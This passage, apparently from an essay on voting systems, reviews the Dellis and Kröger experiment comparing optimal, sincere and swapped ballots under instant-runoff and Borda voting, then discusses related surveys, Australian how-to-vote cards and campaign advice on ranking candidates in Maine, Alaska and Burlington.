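| DBCA, CBAD, CABD | B first, C above D | 26.9% | 41.3% | 19.2% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| BAC, BAC, CAB | ABC | 25.0% | 48.1% | 25.0% | 56.7% | 30.8% |
| BADC, CDAB, DBAC | A first, B second | 27.0% | 36.5% | 26.0% | 35.6% | 12.5% |
| BAC, CAB, CAB | ABC | 22.1% | 54.8% | 22.1% | 35.6% | 9.6% |
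| All six | – | 35.4% | 49.2% | 20.0% | 38.5% | 28.0% |

Participants cast fewer optimal ballots under IRV than under Borda, even though more rankings were usually optimal under IRV. A random ranking would have been optimal 19 percent of the time under IRV and 12 percent under Borda. Some of the optimal IRV ballots were probably luck, because participants cast the same rankings almost as often in profiles where they were not optimal (34.4 percent of the time). Under Borda, participants cast the optimal rankings 49.2 percent of the time, but cast those same rankings only 20.4 percent of the time in profiles where they were not optimal.

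Only a fifth of the IRV ballots were sincere, and 56.7 percent were neither sincere nor optimal, compared with 41.3 percent under Borda.

### Lifting

The most common IRV ballot swapped the participant's top two candidates, which Dellis and Kröger call Lifting. L's supporters cast the same ballot when they compromise for M, so habitual and calculated swaps produce identical ballots.

The first and last profiles in the table show the difference. In both, one of the three computerized voters ranks B first and the other two rank C first. A sincere participant ranks A first, which leaves A and B tied for last place.

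In the first profile, B's computerized supporter ranks C second. If B is eliminated, that ballot passes to C, who wins with three of the four votes. If A is eliminated, B and C tie with two each. A can't win in either case, so putting B first is a real compromise. It guarantees that A is eliminated, raises B's chance of winning from a quarter to a half, and adds $2.50 to the expected payment.

In the last profile, B's supporter ranks A second, so A now ties with C if B drops out. The sincere ballot therefore gives A and B a 25% chance of winning each. Swapping A and B on the ballot raises B's chance to 50% and lowers A's to zero, which costs the participant $2.50 on average.

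Participants could tell these cases apart by working through one transfer of votes. Under IRV, 39.4 percent of participants swapped A and B where it helped them, and 35.6 percent did so where it hurt them. Under Borda, swapping also helps in the first profile and hurts in the last, and 51.9 percent swapped in the first and 9.6 percent in the last.

In the fourth profile, a sincere ballot elects A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, while swapping A and B on the ballot elects B for certain. The sincere ballot can't do worse, yet 56.7 percent swapped. Some may have been copying, since two of the three computerized voters had cast the swapped ballot. Dellis and Kröger call a ballot "Conforming" if it is as close as possible to the other three, measured by how many pairs of candidates it ranks in the opposite order. About 23 percent of ballots were Conforming under IRV and 22 percent under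 Borda, although such a ballot was never the best choice.

Lifting resembles voting for the lesser evil under plurality, and the profiles may have encouraged it. None of the 18 computerized ballots ranks A first, so the participant's favorite always looked hopeless at first glance. At least one computerized voter ranks B first in every profile except the third, where only 17.3 percent of participants swapped, although swapping was optimal. Participants seem to have looked at first choices and backed a candidate who already had some, but this is a guess from six profiles. The experiment did not test what people do when other voters rank their favorite first.

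In a large electorate, a habit like this could have the same effect as a coalition without anyone organizing it. Suppose voters in every group in the election with L, M and R swap their top two choices at the same rate. M gains far more votes than it loses, because 77 of the 100 voters rank M second, and once the rate passes about 18 percent, L is eliminated and M wins. The habit wouldn't make the pushover plan work, though, because more of A's supporters rank C second than rank B second, so their swaps would help C stay ahead of B. There is no good reason to expect the laboratory rate of 38.5 percent in a public election, but even at a much lower rate, some of the rankings researchers treat as sincere would not be.

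### Payments and learning

Participants' expected payments on their first attempts averaged $23.21 under IRV and $28.33 under Borda. Dellis and Kröger list the outcome probabilities for every possible ballot, so one can calculate what simpler ways of voting would have earned on the same six profiles.

| Way of voting | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| A random ranking | $21.31 | $22.44 |
| Participants' actual ballots | $23.21 | $28.33 |
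| Always sincere | $24.27 | $28.33 |
| Always swapping the top two | $24.58 | $28.33 |
| Always optimal | $25.94 | $34.17 |

(The three equal figures for Borda are a coincidence.)

Under IRV, participants would have earned more by always ranking sincerely, without looking at the other ballots. They would have earned slightly more still by always swapping their top two candidates. Either strategy would have produced an optimal ballot in three of the six profiles, or 50 percent, whereas participants cast optimal ballots 35.4 percent of the time. The small advantage of swapping comes from the choice of profiles, so it does not show how swapping would do in other elections.

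The table also suggests that complexity may not be the only explanation. Voting optimally was worth $1.67 more than voting sincerely under IRV and $5.83 more under Borda. Only one election in 24 counted for pay, so the average gain per election was about 7 cents under IRV and 24 cents under Borda. Some participants may have made less effort under IRV because less was at stake. Dellis and Kröger partly account for this by including each ballot's expected payment in a statistical model of the choices, and they still find optimal ballots 11 percentage points less likely under IRV.

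Participants improved little with practice. When they faced the same profile a second time, they changed their ballots 47 percent of the time under IRV and 26 percent under Borda. The share of optimal ballots rose from 35.4 to 38.8 percent under IRV, which could be due to chance, and from 49.2 to 53.5 percent under Borda. Of those who cast an optimal ballot the first time, only 61.5 percent kept it under IRV, compared with 91.9 percent under Borda. Longer decision times were associated with better ballots under Borda but not under IRV.

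Misleading feedback was part of the problem. With four voters, IRV produces many ties, and because these were broken at random, a participant who cast the optimal ballot in the last profile still saw C win half the time. Someone who takes that as a sign of a mistake will switch to a worse ballot. Voters in a large election get even less feedback, but that is because one ballot almost never changes the result, not because of random tie-breaks.

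The study has not been published in a journal. Dellis lists it among his working papers under a new title that begins with "the effect of complexity on voting behavior."

### Does complexity make voters sincere?

The two experiments seem to disagree, and their different ways of counting explain only part of the difference. By the pairwise measure that Van der Straeten and colleagues used, Dellis and Kröger's participants put about 67 percent of pairs in their true order under IRV, counting both attempts. That is well below the 91 percent that Van der Straeten and colleagues found, while random rankings would average 50 percent.

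Complexity alone does not seem to explain the odd habits, because the Paris voters did not show more of them despite having five candidates to rank and 20 other people to predict. They could not see anyone else's ballot before voting. Many also had a favorite with visible support, and their position on the line gave them an obvious ranking to fall back on. Voters who know three ballots and have a favorite whom nobody else ranks first are more tempted to try an insincere ranking.

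The comparison between IRV and Borda is a better test because the same people faced the same profiles under both. It supports the first half of the reformers' argument, that IRV makes strategic ballots harder to find, but gives little support to the second half, that voters will therefore vote sincerely. Sincere ballots made up 20.0 percent of the total under IRV and 18.6 percent under Borda, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the statistical model, sincere ballots that were not optimal were about 6 percentage points more common under IRV when there were three candidates. With four candidates, their frequency did not change significantly, but mistaken swaps were about 11 points more common under IRV.

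A 2024 survey experiment by Simmons and Waterbury in *American Politics Research* points the same way. It asked people about a US Senate election under either plurality or ranked-choice voting. The experiment did not use payments to set preferences, so it classified choices by how respondents made them. A choice was sincere if it followed personal preference and strategic if it depended on who could beat the opponent. This is a looser test than whether a ballot is optimal. Ranked-choice voting appeared to reduce both kinds of choice and leave more people unsure how to decide, though a voter who can't explain her choice may still have ranked the candidates in her true order.

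### Voters who use ranked ballots

New America's *The Voting Experience* cites research by Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey in which 61 percent of voters in American cities with ranked-choice voting found the ballot instructions very easy, compared with 73 percent in plurality cities. About 13 percent said they did not understand ranked-choice voting at all well. Voters can understand how to fill in a ballot much more easily than they can work out which false ranking would help them. Dellis and Kröger's participants had all passed a test on how IRV works.

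A ranked ballot does not seem to make people study the race more closely, either. *Voter Information Search and Ranked Choice Voting* (2023) describes an experiment with 1,488 Americans, who did not look for more information or put in more effort when they had to rank the candidates. This matters for compromise, which depends on knowing how the last round would go.

Other influences on how voters rank candidates are not strategic. On older kinds of ballot, candidates at the top and bottom of the list tend to get extra votes. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (2024) extends this research to ranked ballots in a grid format. A ranking that follows the order of the names is insincere in the technical sense, but it is not manipulation.

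In their experiments, Dellis and Kröger told participants exactly how everyone else had voted and made every ballot decisive. An ordinary voter has at best a poll to go on and almost no chance of changing the result, so working out a strategic vote is harder for her and she has less reason to try. Without guidance, voters in large elections would probably cast even fewer well-calculated false ballots than the participants did, and would rely more on habit. However, a campaign can do the calculation for them.

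### Campaign advice

Australian parties have advised voters on how to rank candidates for about a century. According to the Proportional Representation Society of Australia, party workers at most elections hand arriving voters a how-to-vote card with a complete ranking to copy. Many voters wrongly believe the law requires them to follow it. In *Ranked Choice Voting in Australia and America*, Reilly compared state elections in New South Wales and Queensland with recent elections in Maine and found that endorsements by candidates and parties influence how people rank.

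Whether a party's advice on ranking candidates is strategic depends on where in the ranking it applies. Benjamin, on the website of the campaign group Rank the Vote, recalls that in 2013 the Liberal leader Tony Abbott encouraged his party's voters to rank Labor above the Greens. Liberal voters could do that and still rank the Liberal candidate first, at no risk to that candidate. A compromise vote requires supporters to move their own candidate down, and parties seldom have a reason to print that on a how-to-vote card. Such an appeal is more likely to come from the candidate who stands to gain, or from an outside group that cares more about who loses.

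It is hard to say how many voters would follow a campaign's instructions for ranking candidates. The best figure comes from Maine, where the former congressman Bruce Poliquin suggested in 2022 that his supporters rank him several times on the same ballot. FairVote's *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots* reports that nearly one in four did. The instruction was easy to accept because voters who repeated his name gave up only the chance to rank someone else. Fewer voters would presumably agree to abandon their favorite.

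A fraction of that response would have been enough in Alaska, where the compromise for Begich needed one in thirteen of the voters who ranked Palin first and him second. In Burlington, it needed about one in four of the Wright voters who preferred Montroll to Kiss, so the outcome would have been uncertain. Pushover can fail because too many voters follow it. The plan in the earlier example works with 4 to 9 of A's 45 supporters, but if one in four followed it, that would be 11, enough to elect B.
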